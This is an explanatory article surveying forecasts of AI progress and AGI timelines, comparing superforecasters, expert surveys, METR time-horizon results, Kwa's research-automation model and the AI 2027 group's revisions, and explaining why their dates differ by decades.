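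Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd attributes many of his errors to one decision. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something in between. That was reasonable, but the faster pace continued. If other forecasters did the same, their errors largely share one cause, which makes them weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the same number of independent errors would be.

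A group of enthusiasts did much better at forecasting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews 421 people's forecasts of where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most of the participants were recruited online by the AI Digest newsletter.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
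| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected this to happen later. We therefore can't learn much about who is right about human-level AI from how well they forecast next year's benchmarks, because people who agree on how fast scores will rise can still disagree on how much the scores matter.

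Even METR staff have made forecasts that were too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra raised her estimate to over 100 hours and correctly warned that METR might be unable to measure it.

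Cotra also gave AI a 10% chance of taking over all AI research by the end of 2026, with people no longer needed even for ideas. That has not happened. One outcome is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 10% forecast, but it shows that someone can greatly underestimate AI progress on software tasks without underestimating it in every area.

Cotra suspects that very long tasks may be easier than the trend implies. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, but they can split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. Agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any length, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

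### What do surveys of experts find?

The dates given in surveys of AI researchers have varied considerably. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. Katja Grace and colleagues later surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences. The date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

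In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for when machines would be able to carry out every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

The best recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), uses a more exact question. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast whether and when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

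The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates are earlier than they would be without the condition. A person who held the experts' median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), and it would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

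The same experts' forecasts for METR's tests are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people about 1.5 hours. The experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies a doubling about every two and a half years after 2026. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the level the experts expected for December.

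### A simple model of automated research

Other forecasters calculate a date from assumptions about how research works. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out such a model by Kwa, with eight parameters. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work in AI research. Algorithmic efficiency *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

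where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and compute help, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The fraction *L*/(1 − *f*) reflects a bottleneck in the tasks left to people. If AI does half of the tasks, all the researchers can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. If AI does 99%, each gets 100 times as many. As AI improves, *f* follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa chose this limit and several other assumptions to make the model cautious.

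The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date depends heavily on how much better AI must get to automate each further share of the work. Going from 50% to 99% requires roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute under Kwa's most optimistic assumption, and a more than 200-million-fold increase under his most pessimistic. If effective compute kept growing at the model's starting rate of 13-fold a year, the first increase would take under three years and the second between seven and eight.

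Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, and he calls the parameter values educated guesses. He cannot test it properly against past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

METR's later findings at Anthropic fit the model poorly. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. Even with the highest value he allows for *α*, 0.35, AI would have to do about 86% of the work to double the pace of algorithmic progress. If AI has doubled that pace, the forecast date would be earlier, because either automation has spread much faster than Kwa assumed or research labour matters more than he assumed.

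### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a short timeline, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they gave the later years combined a better than even chance.

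They have since moved their dates in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. By April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

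The group also measures how closely events follow its story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. But revenue has grown faster than in the story, where the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic had about $65 billion that month.

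In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He expected this gain to double every five months and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of spring 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a fourfold speed-up and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten the 21 months to just over nine.

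METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's forecast more than any other evidence. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

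One method extends the recent pace of AI's improvement in research judgement in a straight line, which gives the summer or early autumn of 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that staff report, which gives mid-2028. A third uses only the simulations from the main model in which AI had sped up progress by as much as METR's findings implied, which gives a median of February 2027.

These methods agree less strongly than they seem to, because most of them use evidence from Anthropic. The February date is especially doubtful. The model had given the observed speed-up a very low probability, so its predictions about what comes next may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

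In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks they and others have reacted too strongly. He doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep the best models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. This probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is still far below sevenfold.

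His other main objection is that faster AI research need not lead quickly to AI that can do everything else. METR studied only the first step, so someone who thinks that progress in other fields will have to wait for new data can accept all of METR's findings and still expect human-level AI to arrive late.

Many other forecasters have changed direction along with the *AI 2027* group. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects dates from people who made at least two forecasts. In 2023 and 2024 most moved their dates earlier, and during 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Forecasts that are sensitive to the latest trend will keep changing whenever the trend does. In August 2025, for example, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI would be able to complete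 month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years if the length of tasks it could complete doubled every 170 days. With a doubling time of 100 days, it would reach that point in less than two and a half years.

### Why do the dates differ by decades?

Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different milestones, and some, like OpenAI's, are modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI used its own measurements to decide that it had met its previous goal.

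| Source | Made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR (Kwa's model) | February 2026 | AI can do 99% of the work in AI research | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Affordable AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
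| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (goal) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Differences in definition don't fully explain why forecasts disagree. Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, while the median expert gave a 25% chance of something similar by 2039, even assuming that it would happen this century. Timing may explain part of that gap. The panel answered before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Kwa's model and OpenAI's September target also predate all three. The panel's next answers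 will be more informative than a guess about how its members would have responded to the news.

The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The institute's question has no such condition, so a panel member who expected strict regulation could reasonably give a later date.

More fundamentally, forecasters disagree about whether to extend recent trends or to start from how often such predictions have come true. Someone who knew only that AI research began in 1956 and had not produced human-level AI in 70 years could apply Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky used for coin tosses. The rule gives a 1 in 72 chance of human-level AI in the next year and a 50% chance by around 2097. That calculation ignores everything AI has learned to do since 1956. Extending a trend uses this evidence, but the forecaster has to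 assume the trend will continue and guess what point on it counts as human-level AI. The panel's dates fall between the results of these two approaches.

Staff at AI companies also have an advantage over outsiders because they use models months before the public does and can see how much those models help. Company leaders' forecasts have been fairly good since 2025, which suggests that this knowledge is useful, even though they gain from optimism about their products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that METR's assessment should not have surprised anyone who had believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at slightly less than 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

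Forecasts based on inside knowledge can also be wrong. Tadepalli had assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of Google DeepMind, but Google's latest public models have largely caught up. Google's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic's. Google may still be behind on unreleased models, but its recovery is some evidence that AI's help with research does not yet decide which company leads.
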